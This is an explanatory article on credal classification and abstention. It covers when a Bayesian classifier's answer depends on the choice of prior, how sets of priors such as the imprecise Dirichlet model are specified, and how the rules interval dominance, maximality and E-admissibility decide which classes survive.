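# Abstaining when a classification depends on the choice of prior

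## What it means for a classification to depend on the prior

Classification assigns a case to one of several classes based on its features, for example an email to "spam" or "not spam". A Bayesian classifier starts from a prior, the probabilities an analyst assigns to classes, parameters or models before taking the data at hand into account. It then updates the prior on the data by Bayes' rule to get the posterior. If all errors are equally bad, the classifier returns the class with the highest posterior probability.

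The prior is partly a matter of choice, so two careful analysts can choose different ones. In most cases they will still get the same class. In some they will not, and then the class depends as much on the choice of prior as on the evidence. The textbook chapter *Classification* says this may be acceptable when somebody has carefully elicited the prior from domain knowledge, but that in practice people usually use a uniform prior by default without investigating further.

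### Bayes' rule and a worked example

For a case with features x, the posterior probability of class c is

P(c | x) = P(c) × P(x | c) / P(x)

Here P(c) is the prior probability of the class, and P(x | c), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing these features in a member of that class. The denominator is the same for every class and only makes the probabilities sum to one. With two classes, A and B, it cancels if we work in odds:

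P(A | x) / P(B | x) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

Suppose the features are three times as probable under A as under B. One analyst gives A a prior of 0.2. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, the posterior odds are 0.75, and the posterior probability of A is 0.75/1.75, or 0.43, so the classifier returns B. A colleague gives A a prior of 0.4. The prior odds are then 0.67, the posterior odds are 2, and the posterior probability is 0.67, so the classifier returns A.

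Both colleagues did the arithmetic correctly, and they agree about the evidence. The classification changes at a prior of 0.25, where prior odds of 3 to 1 against A cancel evidence of 3 to 1 in its favour. To agree on the classification, they only need to agree on whether the prior is above or below 0.25.

### Three places where a prior enters

The example varied the prior on class frequencies, the most visible of the three. A classifier also needs likelihoods, and estimating them from data requires a second prior, on the model's parameters. The tutorial *Classification with Imprecise Probability* (de Campos, Antonucci and Corani, 2010) treats such a prior as s hidden observations added to the real ones. If an outcome occurred n₁ times in n trials, and the prior assigns it a proportion t of the hidden observations, its estimated probability is (n₁ + st) / (n + s).

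Suppose the prior is equivalent to one hidden observation. After 43 blue marbles in 100 draws, the estimated chance of blue is between 43/101 and 44/101, depending on the colour of the hidden marble, a gap of about one percentage point. After 2 blue marbles in 3 draws, it is between 2/4 and 3/4. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent of each other within each class, multiplies one such estimate per feature. Estimates for unusual feature values are based on few observations, so the prior can greatly change the result for a case with such values, but has little effect on a case with common ones.

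The third prior concerns the models themselves. Corani and Mignatti (2014), in *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, predicted where Alpine marmots dig burrows in an Italian valley from six covariates such as altitude and slope. Six covariates have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, and each subset gives its own logistic regression. Bayesian model averaging keeps all 64 and weights their predictions:

P(burrow | x, D) = Σ P(burrow | x, D, mᵢ) × P(mᵢ | D)

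where D is the training data and the weight P(mᵢ | D) is proportional to the prior probability of model mᵢ times the probability that the model gives to the data.

A neutral prior over models is hard to define. Statisticians call both of the following priors non-informative, though they weight the models differently. The first gives all 64 models equal probability. Because 20 of them have exactly three covariates and only one has none, this prior puts 31% on a model of size three and under 2% on the empty model. The second is flat over the number of covariates, so it puts 14% on each size.

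### Stable and prior-dependent cases

An analyst can collect all the priors that seem reasonable into a set instead of defending a single one. Both this set and the set of posteriors it yields are called credal sets. The lower and upper probabilities of a class are the smallest and largest posterior probabilities that any prior in the set gives it. If the set in the worked example holds every prior for A from 0.2 to 0.4, then A has lower probability 0.43 and upper probability 0.67, and B has lower probability 0.33 and upper probability 0.57. Some methods start from the bounds instead of from priors. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), for example, defines its credal set as all the distributions that respect a lower and an upper probability for each class.

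A case is prior-dependent if its most probable class changes from one prior in the set to another. It is stable if the most probable class is the same under every prior, and many papers call such a case "safe". With two classes, A and B, the case is stable and the answer is A if the lower probability of A is above 1/2. The case is prior-dependent if 1/2 lies strictly between the lower and upper probabilities of A. With three or more classes, the check requires comparing the classes in pairs, using a relation called dominance. A credal classifier makes these comparisons and returns every class that no other class dominates.

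A classification can be uncertain and still be stable under changes of prior. Suppose we average two models whose posterior weights depend heavily on the prior. For one case, the models give class A probabilities of 0.52 and 0.53. The average stays between those figures whatever the weights, so the classification is always A, though only narrowly. For another case, the first model gives A a probability of 0.40 and the second gives it 0.95. This case is prior-dependent because the average rises as the prior shifts weight to the second model, and the classification changes from B to A once that model has about 18% of the weight.

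Suppose we fix one prior, and it leads to weights of 78% and 22%. The average is then 0.52 for both cases, and no one can tell them apart from that score alone because averaging removes the difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the same point with coins. A coin known to be fair lands heads with probability 1/2, and so does a coin we know nothing about, if we express our ignorance as a uniform prior over its bias.

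A single score is enough to identify the prior-dependent cases when there are two classes and only the class frequencies are in doubt. Moving the prior from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, multiplies the posterior odds of every case by the same factor, about 2.7, so the prior-dependent cases are exactly those whose scores fall between two fixed cut-offs. Changing a prior on parameters or models shifts the odds by different factors in different cases, so cut-offs on a single score no longer identify the prior-dependent ones.

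How poorly a single probability score identifies prior-dependent cases varies with the data. De Campos and colleagues ran naive Bayes on 4,500 images of surfaces such as textiles, carpets and wood, in 24 classes. About 5% of the images were prior-dependent. Naive Bayes was 56% accurate on those and 94% accurate on the stable ones, yet it gave half of the prior-dependent images a probability above 90%. On Spambase, a two-class data set of 4,600 cases, low scores were also misleading, since about half of the cases that scored under 55% were stable. The score worked better on Spect, a data set of 300 cases, where every case under 75% was prior-dependent, though so were some that scored high.

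Naive Bayes is a somewhat unfair test, since its independence assumption is known to push probabilities towards 0 and 1. A classifier with better probabilities might give high probabilities to fewer prior-dependent cases. But the problem is probably not confined to naive Bayes. Corani and Mignatti report that such cases are also hard to spot from the posterior of a model average. They point out that finding them without a credal classifier would require retraining the average under many different priors and comparing the predictions, which people seldom do.

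### Relative to a classifier and a set of priors

Corani and Antonucci (2012), in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, warn against treating prior-dependence as a feature of the patient or image itself, because the same case can be prior-dependent under one credal classifier and stable under another.

In the worked example, the case is prior-dependent when the prior ranges from 0.2 to 0.4. Raising the bottom of the range to 0.3 makes the case stable, because the posterior of A then runs from 0.56 to 0.67. The case is also stable under the original range if a classifier extracts more from the features, so that the evidence favours A by 5 to 1 and the lowest posterior is 0.56.

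Both effects appear in experiments. In the marmot study, Corani and Mignatti held the data and the 64 models fixed and changed only the set of priors. The first set gave all six covariates the same prior chance of inclusion and let that common value vary from 0.05 to 0.95. With this set, 2% to 8% of cases were prior-dependent, depending on the size of the training set. The second set let each covariate's chance vary separately over the same range, which allows many more combinations, and the share of prior-dependent cases was much higher. A third set, with ranges taken from interviews with three experts, brought the share down again. All three sets are defensible, and the first two are both meant to express near-ignorance about which covariates matter.

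Across 40 data sets, Corani and Antonucci combined the same kind of simple classifiers in two ways, with very similar sets of priors over them. Ordinary Bayesian weighting left 6% of cases prior-dependent on average. A method that smooths the weights logarithmically left 1%, because the smoothed weights hardly respond to the prior, not because the cases were any easier. A low share of prior-dependent cases is therefore weak evidence of reliability on its own, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which classifier and set of priors produced it.

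### Abstaining, and what it costs

A system abstains when it declines to return a single class for a case. It may instead return several classes, return nothing, or defer the case to a person or another decision-maker. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines two quantities that describe any system that abstains. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system returns a single class, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases. A system that answers 900 cases out of 1,000 and gets 45 of them wrong has a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of 5%. Neither number means much without the other, since a system can reach a very low selective risk by answering only a few easy cases.

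Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), is the classical rule for when to abstain. It assigns a loss of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct answer, and d to an abstention. If the most probable class has posterior probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should answer only when p is at least 1 − d. With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. With two classes and d of 0.5 or more, the system never abstains, because the more probable class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

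An organisation that cannot assign a loss to abstaining can instead set a ceiling on selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a floor on coverage and minimise selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both formulations lead to the same kind of strategy as when the loss from abstaining is known, which is to compute the expected loss of answering each case and answer those below a threshold. Only the threshold differs, with some randomisation for cases that fall exactly on it.

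Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the rejection threshold the posterior falls on, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that when the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the posterior exceeds 0.88 or 0.96. A doubtful prior can lead to a wrong decision if it puts the estimated posterior on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the posteriors contain estimation errors. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, attribute the difficulty to the classical theory's assumption that the true distribution is known, which means the theory accounts for noise in the outcomes but not for the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

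The two model-averaging cases show that Chow's rule doesn't test whether the answer depends on the prior. At d = 0.2, it abstains under every prior on the case that stays at 0.52 or 0.53, even though the choice of prior doesn't affect the answer. On the case that ranges from 0.40 to 0.95, it answers A under priors that give the second model more than about 73% of the weight and abstains under the others. An analyst who used only one of the priors that lead to A would see a confident answer and no sign that it depended on the prior.

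To compare ways of abstaining, researchers plot accuracy on the answered cases against the share of cases rejected, which is one minus coverage. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010) introduced this accuracy-rejection curve for medical classifiers in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*. The curve starts at the classifier's accuracy when it answers every case and, by convention, ends at 100% when it answers none. A user who needs a given accuracy can choose the classifier that reaches it with the fewest rejections. Two classifiers' curves can cross, as in one of the paper's simulations, where a support vector machine was more accurate than a random forest with no rejection (87% to 85%) but less accurate at 50% rejection.

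The curve also has an upper bound. If a classifier is right on 85% of all cases and ranks those cases above the ones it gets wrong, it can answer 85% of cases without error. At 90% coverage, its accuracy is at most 0.85/0.90, or about 94%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure real systems by their distance from this bound.

A system that abstains on exactly the prior-dependent cases appears on such a plot as one point, because the set of priors fixes its coverage. Drawing a whole curve requires a score for ranking the cases. For example, *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) builds a credal set from the predictions of ten classifiers, computes several measures of the uncertainty in that set, and rejects the most uncertain predictions first. Without a curve, the fair comparison is with a single-score rule whose threshold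 gives the same coverage, since it is easier to be right on the remaining cases when a system abstains more often.

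## Choosing the set of priors to test

The set of priors determines which cases a system abstains on, so an analyst should be able to explain what knowledge the set represents. That knowledge may be a rough frequency, a table of counts, a prior that seems nearly right, a list of candidate models or expert judgement, and the way to specify the set depends on which it is.

### Intervals for class frequencies

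The simplest set gives every class a lowest and a highest prior probability:

lᵢ ≤ P(cᵢ) ≤ uᵢ for every class cᵢ, with the probabilities summing to 1

An analyst who knows only roughly how common each class is can give each class's prior an interval, perhaps because 20% of patients have a disease at one clinic and 40% at another. With two classes, one interval is enough. With three or more, the intervals constrain each other, and some bounds may be impossible to reach. Suppose A has the interval 0.2 to 0.7, B has 0.3 to 0.5 and C has 0.2 to 0.4. B and C take up at least 0.5, so A cannot exceed 0.5, and the stated 0.7 makes the set look wider than it is. *Using Extreme Prior Probabilities on the Naive Credal Classifier* (Moral-García, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) gives the general check for whether every bound can be reached. Each upper bound plus the lower bounds of all the other classes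 must be at most 1, and each lower bound plus the upper bounds of the others must be at least 1.

Sometimes experts disagree, and each supplies a complete prior. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (Cozman, 2013) works with sets that contain all the weighted averages of a few such priors. Such a set has infinitely many members, but the lowest and highest posterior probabilities always occur at the original priors. The analyst therefore needs to apply Bayes' rule only to those, which takes three calculations if there are three experts.

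### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Often the analyst has counts from a sample and no prior knowledge at all. The standard set for this situation is the imprecise Dirichlet model. It consists of Dirichlet distributions, the priors that work like s hidden observations, with a share tⱼ of them in class j. The model fixes s and admits every way of dividing the hidden observations among the classes:

0 < tⱼ < 1 for every class j, with the shares summing to 1

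If nⱼ of n real observations fall in class j, moving all the hidden observations out of the class, and then all of them into it, gives the lower and upper probabilities:

nⱼ / (n + s) and (nⱼ + s) / (n + s)

Before any data arrive, the bounds are 0 and 1. After n observations, the gap between them is s / (n + s). Bernard (2006) points out in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that the gap therefore falls to half after s observations.

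*Inferences from Multinomial Data* (Walley, 1996) proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model for problems such as predicting the next marble from a bag of unknown contents. Its inferences were meant not to depend on how the analyst lists the possible outcomes. Uniform priors fail this requirement. Suppose six draws produce one red marble, three blue and two green. A uniform prior in effect adds one observation to each category, so the probability of red on the next draw is 2/8 if the categories are "red" and "not red", but 2/9 if they are red, blue and green. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1 gives a range of 1/7 to 2/7 for either list.

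To see how s affects a classification, suppose a sample contains 6 members of class A and 4 of class B, and the system must predict the next case's class from these counts alone. The table also shows a sample ten times as large.

| Members of A and B | s | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 1 | 0.545 to 0.636 | 0.364 to 0.455 |
| 6 and 4 | 2 | 0.500 to 0.667 | 0.333 to 0.500 |
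| 60 and 40 | 1 | 0.594 to 0.604 | 0.396 to 0.406 |
| 60 and 40 | 2 | 0.588 to 0.608 | 0.392 to 0.412 |

In the small sample with s = 1, A wins under every prior. With s = 2, the intervals touch at 0.5, because putting both hidden observations in B gives A and B six each. No prior in the set reaches 0.5, since the model requires every share to be above 0. But the test that de Campos and colleagues use requires the lower limit of the ratio of A's probability to B's to exceed 1. Here that limit is exactly 1, so the system abstains. Moral-García and colleagues count a tie as a win, so under their rule the system would answer A. Any s above 2 leads to abstention under both rules.

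A wins under every prior if its lead in the counts is greater than s. The proportions are the same in both samples, but A leads by 2 in the small one and by 20 in the large one, so in the large sample A wins with either value of s. The choice of s therefore matters only when the counts are close, but then it alone can determine whether the system abstains.

Trying a few standard priors would not reveal that the classification depends on the prior. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) lists four that statisticians use when they have no initial bias. With d classes, they correspond to s = 0, 1, d/2 and d. All four divide the hidden observations equally among the classes, so they cannot change which class has the highest count. An analyst who tried all four on the small sample would get A every time.

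The usual advice is to set s to 1 or 2. Bernard explains that as s approaches 0, a single observation of a category makes that category practically certain. As s grows without limit, the set expands to include every possible prior, and no amount of data changes the conclusions. With two categories, a value of at least 1 makes the results consistent with some standard frequentist tests, and there are arguments for 2 when there are many categories. Neither value covers the uniform prior on a problem with 24 classes, which amounts to 24 hidden observations, though Bernard considers that prior unreasonable when there are many categories. Bernard described the choice of s as unsettled, and the arguments for 1 and 2 concern statistical inference in general, not how well a classifier abstains.

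### Contaminating a reference prior

An analyst may have a prior that seems about right and want to allow for some error in it. The usual set for this purpose mixes the reference prior, π₀, with a small fraction ε of some other distribution q:

π = (1 − ε) π₀ + ε q, for any q in a class Q

Suppose the reference prior gives A a probability of 0.3, ε is 0.1, and q can be anything. The prior for A then ranges from 0.27 to 0.37. In the worked example where the evidence favours A by 3 to 1, the classification changes at a prior of 0.25, so A wins under every prior in this set. The case becomes prior-dependent once ε exceeds 1/6. Researchers also use the formula to measure how far a model's learned distributions can shift before a prediction changes.

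When the prior concerns a model's parameters, even a small ε can have a large effect. *Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* (2008) gives the posterior mean under a contaminated prior as an average of the posterior means under π₀ and q, with weights that depend on how well each predicted the data. If ε is 0.05 and the data are 100 times as probable under q as under π₀, q receives 84% of the weight. If Q includes every distribution, some will fit the data this well by chance, so analysts often restrict Q to distributions that somebody might reasonably hold.

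The set of priors depends on how π₀ and q are mixed, so "10% contamination" doesn't fully describe it. *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (2019) also studies geometric mixing, in which π is proportional to π₀^(1 − ε) · q^ε. Suppose again that π₀ gives A a probability of 0.3 and ε is 0.1, and let q give A a probability of 0.01. Ordinary mixing gives A a prior of 0.27, and the classifier returns A. Geometric mixing gives 0.23, and the classifier returns B.

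### Minimum weights, and why sets exclude 0 and 1

Corani and Antonucci needed a set of priors over the k models in an ensemble, with no knowledge of which model was best. They required only that each model receive a minimum weight:

P(mⱼ) ≥ ε for every model mⱼ, with the weights summing to 1

If each of k models must have a weight of at least ε, each model's weight can range from ε to 1 − (k − 1)ε. The set of priors has k corners, each of which gives one model the maximum weight and the others the minimum. Corani and Antonucci set ε to 0.01. With 10 models, that allows weights from 0.01 to 0.91. With 64 models the maximum is only 0.37, and with 100 the set shrinks to the uniform prior. The same ε therefore represents much less ignorance when there are many models.

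Each model needs a minimum prior weight, ε, because the system could not learn if the weights ran all the way from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability of the data under that model, so a weight of zero stays zero, and a prior that gives one model all the weight still does so after any amount of data. If the set contains such a prior for every model, each model's posterior weight will always range from 0 to 1. With a minimum weight, enough evidence can put one model ahead under every prior. For two models and an ε of 0.01, the prior odds run from 1:99 to 99:1, so this happens once the data are more than 99 times as probable under one model as under the other.

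Weights close to 0 cause a milder form of the same problem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a bound for a system that averages several predictors and receives a penalty of −log p for each outcome, where p is the probability it had assigned to that outcome. Its total penalty exceeds that of any one predictor by at most −log w, where w is that predictor's initial weight. With natural logarithms, the bound is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01 and 9.2 for a weight of 0.0001, and it grows without limit as the weight approaches 0.

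The imprecise Dirichlet model can learn even though its initial range for each class is 0 to 1, because each prior in the set counts as only s hidden observations and real ones soon outnumber them. This is possible because the set stops short of complete ignorance. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) calls such a set "near-ignorant", meaning that it doesn't restrict the probabilities for the next observation but does restrict those for combinations of observations. With s = 1, for example, every prior in the set gives a probability of at most 0.125 to drawing a blue marble and then a red one, whereas the probability for a bag that is half blue and half red would be 0.25. Sets with fewer restrictions can be so wide that data never narrow the answer.

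Extreme priors still cause trouble in naive Bayes when a count is zero. If a feature value never occurs with class A in the training data, its lower probability in that class is 0. Naive Bayes multiplies the feature probabilities together, so A cannot beat any other class, however strongly the remaining features support it. De Campos and colleagues deal with this by mixing a small share of the uniform prior into each prior in the set, which removes the extremes. With two classes and a share of 0.05, tⱼ for a class runs from 0.025 to 0.975 rather than 0 to 1.

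They tried this on a data set about the quality of stored squash, in which many counts are zero. The share of cases that received a single class rose from 32% to 42%. Abstention was also better targeted, since naive Bayes was right on 70% of the single-class cases and 64% of the others before trimming, and on 80% and 56% after it. The size of the gain may not be typical, because this is one data set, chosen because it has the problem. In the 6-to-4 sample, the same trimming would raise the lowest probability of A at s = 2 from 0.500 to 0.504, and A would strictly win again.

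### Ranges from experts

Experts can often give a range when they can't give a number, as they did for each covariate in the marmot study. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, ask for ranges for both the expected proportions and the number of hidden observations:

s between s₁ and s₂, and each tⱼ between its own lower and upper bound

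Few experts have an opinion about s, so the analyst asks them about imaginary data. The application is a safety system with several redundant components, in which most failures should involve only one component. To get s₂, the analyst asks how many single failures in a row would make the expert halve the upper probability of a multiple failure. To get s₁, the analyst asks how many multiple failures would make the expert halve the lower probability of a single failure. Troffaes and colleagues consider 10 and 1, respectively, reasonable answers in their example.

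The example also shows that the usual values of s can be a bad choice when prior knowledge is available. The expert expects 1.5% of failures to involve three of the four components, but none of the 36 failures in the data did. With s = 2, the estimate falls from 1.5% to about 0.08%, and with s between 1 and 10 it ranges from 0.04% to 0.33%. The data hardly justify such a large drop, because even if the expert were exactly right, there would be a 58% chance of seeing no triple failures among 36. Troffaes and colleagues call s = 2 an "excessively poor choice" here, though it is commonly recommended for analysts with no prior knowledge.

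A range for s also helps when the data contradict the expert, because the wider interval it produces is a sign of the conflict. Suppose national statistics put the share of double failures in a two-line power network at 10% to 20%, but 3 of the 11 failures (27%) on the local network were double. With s fixed at 4, the estimate runs from 22.7% to 25.3%. If s can be anything from 1 to 4, the upper end rises to 26.7%, because priors with a smaller s give the data more weight.

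Some experts can defend only a single statement, such as being 90% confident that a program fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a method that considers every prior consistent with such a statement and reports the most pessimistic result, so the expert doesn't have to specify the rest of the distribution. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and the program passes 1,000 independent tests. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the remaining 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a program that misses the requirement is most likely to pass the tests. Even under that prior, confidence that the program meets the requirement rises from 90% to about 96%.

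### Averaging over the priors, or keeping the set

Many Bayesians would object that sets of priors are unnecessary. An analyst who is unsure which prior is right can assign a probability to each one (a prior over the priors) and then average. This stays within ordinary probability theory, and if those probabilities are right, no other way of choosing a single class has a lower expected error rate. It also uses information that a set leaves out, since the analyst may find the middle of a range more plausible than its ends.

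An average of priors is another single prior, so its score doesn't show any disagreement among them. People can also dispute the weights. In the worked example, the two colleagues' priors for A were 0.2 and 0.4, and the evidence favoured A by 3 to 1. Equal weights give a prior of 0.3, and the classifier returns A. If the prior of 0.2 gets more than three quarters of the weight, the classifier returns B.

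Weighting the possible priors equally does not always determine the classification, because the result can depend on the scale used to spread the weight. Suppose the prior could be anything from 0.05 to 0.5. Spreading the weight evenly over the probabilities gives an average prior of 0.275, and the classifier returns A. Spreading it evenly over the log odds, an equally natural scale, gives an average prior of 0.218, and the classifier returns B.

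Defenders of sets of priors also argue that averaging confuses ignorance with indifference. De Campos and colleagues note that, under a uniform prior, someone who knows nothing about a bag of red and blue marbles should be willing to pay 0.5 for a bet that returns 1 if the next marble is blue, and the same for red. Under the imprecise Dirichlet model, the lower probability of each colour is 0, so this person would pay nothing for either bet. A uniform prior also gives an unknown coin the same probability of heads as a coin known to be fair. Bernard points out that the imprecise Dirichlet model can distinguish such situations. With s = 1, it gives blue a probability range of 0 to 1 before any draws and 0.4975 to 0.5025 after 100 blue and 100 red marbles are drawn.

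*Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) argues that no single distribution can express prior ignorance. If we know nothing, we have no reason to treat the categories differently, and the probability of one category, such as red, should not depend on how we divide up the others. But equal treatment gives red a probability of 1/2 when the categories are "red" and "not red", and 1/3 when they are red, blue and green. A convinced Bayesian could reply that we are never completely ignorant, and that how we list the categories reflects something we know.

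Philosophers call beliefs represented by a set of probabilities "imprecise credences", and recent defenders stress that a set behaves differently from a tie. With a single prior of 0.25 for A and evidence of 3 to 1 favoring A, the two classes are equally probable, and raising the evidence to 3.2 to 1 makes A more probable. With priors from 0.2 to 0.4, the case is still prior-dependent at 3.2 to 1 and remains so until the evidence exceeds 4 to 1. These defenders argue that a slight addition to one side should not sway someone who truly has no idea how to weigh the considerations.

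Critics answer that the edge of the set is arbitrary too, since there is no clear reason to choose a range of 0.2 to 0.4 over 0.18 to 0.42. The choice matters in practice. With the 6-to-4 sample, the system answers at s = 1 and abstains at s = 2, and there are good arguments for both values. Defenders concede that the edges are vague, but they distinguish two kinds of arbitrariness. One comes from putting an exact number on a vague judgement, which any formal method does. The other comes from favouring one way of weighing the evidence over another without a reason, which they think a set avoids. Critics doubt that the distinction holds, because deciding which priors are reasonable enough to include relies on the same kind of intuition as choosing one. Some arbitrariness is probably unavoidable. Sterkenburg describes the view, common among Bayesians, that every prior contains assumptions nobody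 can justify absolutely, and it is hard to see why a set of priors would be different.

Choosing a single prior and choosing the bounds of a set of priors can both be arbitrary, but the consequences differ for a classifier that can abstain. A small change to a single prior can switch the answer from A to B, while a small change to the bounds of a set that already has some width switches the classifier between answering and abstaining. If wrong answers are worse than abstentions, a mistake in setting the bounds is less serious.

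Another objection is that abstaining wastes information. People who forecast political events with precise probabilities do better than chance, even on questions where a wide range might seem more honest. Defenders of sets of priors reply that a good record in one field is little evidence about another, and that giving a range is not the same as guessing at random. But some evidence from classifiers supports the critics. In the experiment with images of surfaces, naive Bayes was right on 56% of the prior-dependent cases, while random guessing among 24 classes would be right on about 4%, so its best guesses were unreliable but still informative. When a system has to return a single class, averaging over the priors is a reasonable way to choose it. Most defenders of sets would accept a best guess in that situation, but they would still use the set to describe what the analyst believes.

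An analyst who keeps the set can at least find out which abstentions depend on how large the set is. Bernard notes that the intervals of the imprecise Dirichlet model are nested, so a class that wins under every prior at s = 2 also does so at s = 1. Running the classifier at both values identifies the cases where it abstains at s = 2 but not at s = 1, so that abstaining depends on the analyst's choice of s.

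## Testing whether every prior gives the same class

A set of priors usually has infinitely many members, so nobody can run a classifier under each one and compare the answers. For many classical classifiers, a short calculation can instead find the prior that is worst for a given class. Researchers use three different rules for when one class rules out another, and the choice of rule determines what the calculation has to find.

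### Three rules for which classes survive

Each rule takes the set of posteriors for a case, removes some classes and returns the rest:

- Interval dominance: A removes B if min P(A | x) > max P(B | x)
- Maximality: A removes B if min [P(A | x) − P(B | x)] > 0
- E-admissibility: A survives if, under at least one prior, P(A | x) ≥ P(c | x) for every class c

Interval dominance compares A's lower probability with B's upper probability, and these may come from different priors. Maximality compares the two classes under the same prior, and A must be more probable than B under every prior. Corani and Antonucci use this rule in their credal classifiers. E-admissibility considers all the classes together instead of in pairs, and keeps those that are best under at least one prior. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) credits this idea to Isaac Levi.

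Corani and Mignatti prove that interval dominance and maximality agree when there are two classes. If A beats B under every prior, A's probability is always above 1/2 and B's is always below it, so A's lower probability exceeds B's upper probability. E-admissibility gives the same answer apart from ties, so the choice of rule matters only with three or more classes.

Suppose two priors lead to the posteriors (0.50, 0.42, 0.08) and (0.38, 0.32, 0.30) for classes A, B and C, and the set also contains every weighted average of the two. B's upper probability of 0.42 exceeds A's lower probability of 0.38, so interval dominance does not remove B. But A leads B by 0.08 in one posterior and by 0.06 in the other, so it leads B by between 0.06 and 0.08 in every average, and maximality removes B. Maximality also removes C, so only A is left and the case is stable.

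Interval dominance keeps B because it uses only the interval for each class. Those intervals allow the posterior (0.38, 0.42, 0.20), in which B is the most probable class, but no prior in the set produces that posterior.

Now suppose the two posteriors are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). A is more probable than B in the first and C is more probable than B in the second, but neither is always more probable than B, so maximality keeps B. E-admissibility removes B and returns A and C, because B is never the most probable class. B always has probability 0.3, while A and C always add up to 0.7, so at least one of them has 0.35 or more.

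| Posteriors that span the set | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.42, 0.08) and (0.38, 0.32, 0.30) | A, B | A | A |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C |

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, proves that the lists are always nested in this way. Every class that survives E-admissibility also survives maximality, and every class that survives maximality also survives interval dominance. The proof covers decisions in general, where each option's gain depends on an uncertain outcome. In one example, a person chooses among six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. Interval dominance leaves five of the bets, maximality four and E-admissibility three.

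The rules work for any gains, so they also apply when some errors are more serious than others. The system then compares the expected losses of the possible answers instead of the probabilities of the classes. *Credal discrete classifier* (Chen, Gilet and colleagues, 2025), for example, computes a range for the risk of each answer and may return several classes.

### Which rule to use

Ignoring ties, maximality and E-admissibility abstain on the same cases. If E-admissibility returns only one class, that class is the most probable under every prior, so maximality also returns it alone. Conversely, if maximality returns only one class, E-admissibility returns the same one, because every E-admissible class is also maximal. Both rules therefore return a single class exactly when the case is stable, and they differ only in which classes they list for a prior-dependent case.

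Interval dominance can return several classes for a stable case, as it did with the first pair of posteriors. With three or more classes, a system that uses it will sometimes abstain even though every prior in the set gives the same answer.

Troffaes gives an argument for E-admissibility over maximality that also works for the second pair of posteriors. Someone who has to name one class could toss a fair coin between A and C. Their chance of being right would be half the combined probability of A and C, which is 0.35 under every prior in the set. Naming B gives a chance of only 0.30, so it is worse than the coin toss whichever prior is right. No random choice between classes can beat an E-admissible class under every prior.

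However, the argument is about choosing a single class. Leaving out B is harder to justify if the list goes to a person who will investigate further, because B has a probability of 0.3 under every prior, while the probabilities of A and C can each be as low as 0.2.

With any of the rules, if the set of priors includes the one an ordinary classifier would use, the credal classifier's list of classes always includes the ordinary classifier's answer. The list may include other classes too, but if it has only one, that class is the ordinary classifier's answer.

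### How many comparisons the rules need

Checking the corners of the set is enough for maximality, as it is for lower and upper probabilities. When a posterior is a weighted average of the posteriors at the corners, A's lead over B is the same weighted average of A's leads at those corners. So if A leads B at every corner, it leads B throughout the set.

Finding every E-admissible class requires checking more than the corners. Suppose the posteriors for classes A, B and C are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) at one corner and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) at the other. A is best at the first corner and C at the second, but B is best halfway between them, where the posterior is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). An analyst who checked only the corners would correctly conclude that the case is prior-dependent, but would leave B off the list of E-admissible classes.

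A class is E-admissible if at least one posterior in the set makes it at least as probable as each of the others. When linear constraints describe the set, the analyst can search for such a posterior by solving a linear programme, a problem in which the constraints and the quantity to optimise are linear. Standard software solves such problems exactly. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) recommends applying maximality first, then solving a programme only for each class that remains.

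Troffaes compares how much computation the three rules require. With n classes, interval dominance needs 2n bounds, maximality needs n² − n comparisons, and E-admissibility needs n linear programmes, each with additional constraints. For the 24 classes in the experiment with images of surfaces, that means 48 bounds, 552 comparisons or 24 programmes.

Sorting the classes first halves the maximum number of comparisons for maximality, from 552 to 276 for 24 classes. The method, from *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019), is to pick any one prior from the set and rank the classes by how good they are under it. A class cannot dominate one that ranks above it, because it is worse under the chosen prior.

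Checking only whether a case is stable takes even less work. The top-ranked class is the only one that could win under every prior, so the system compares it with each of the other 23 classes and abstains as soon as a comparison fails.

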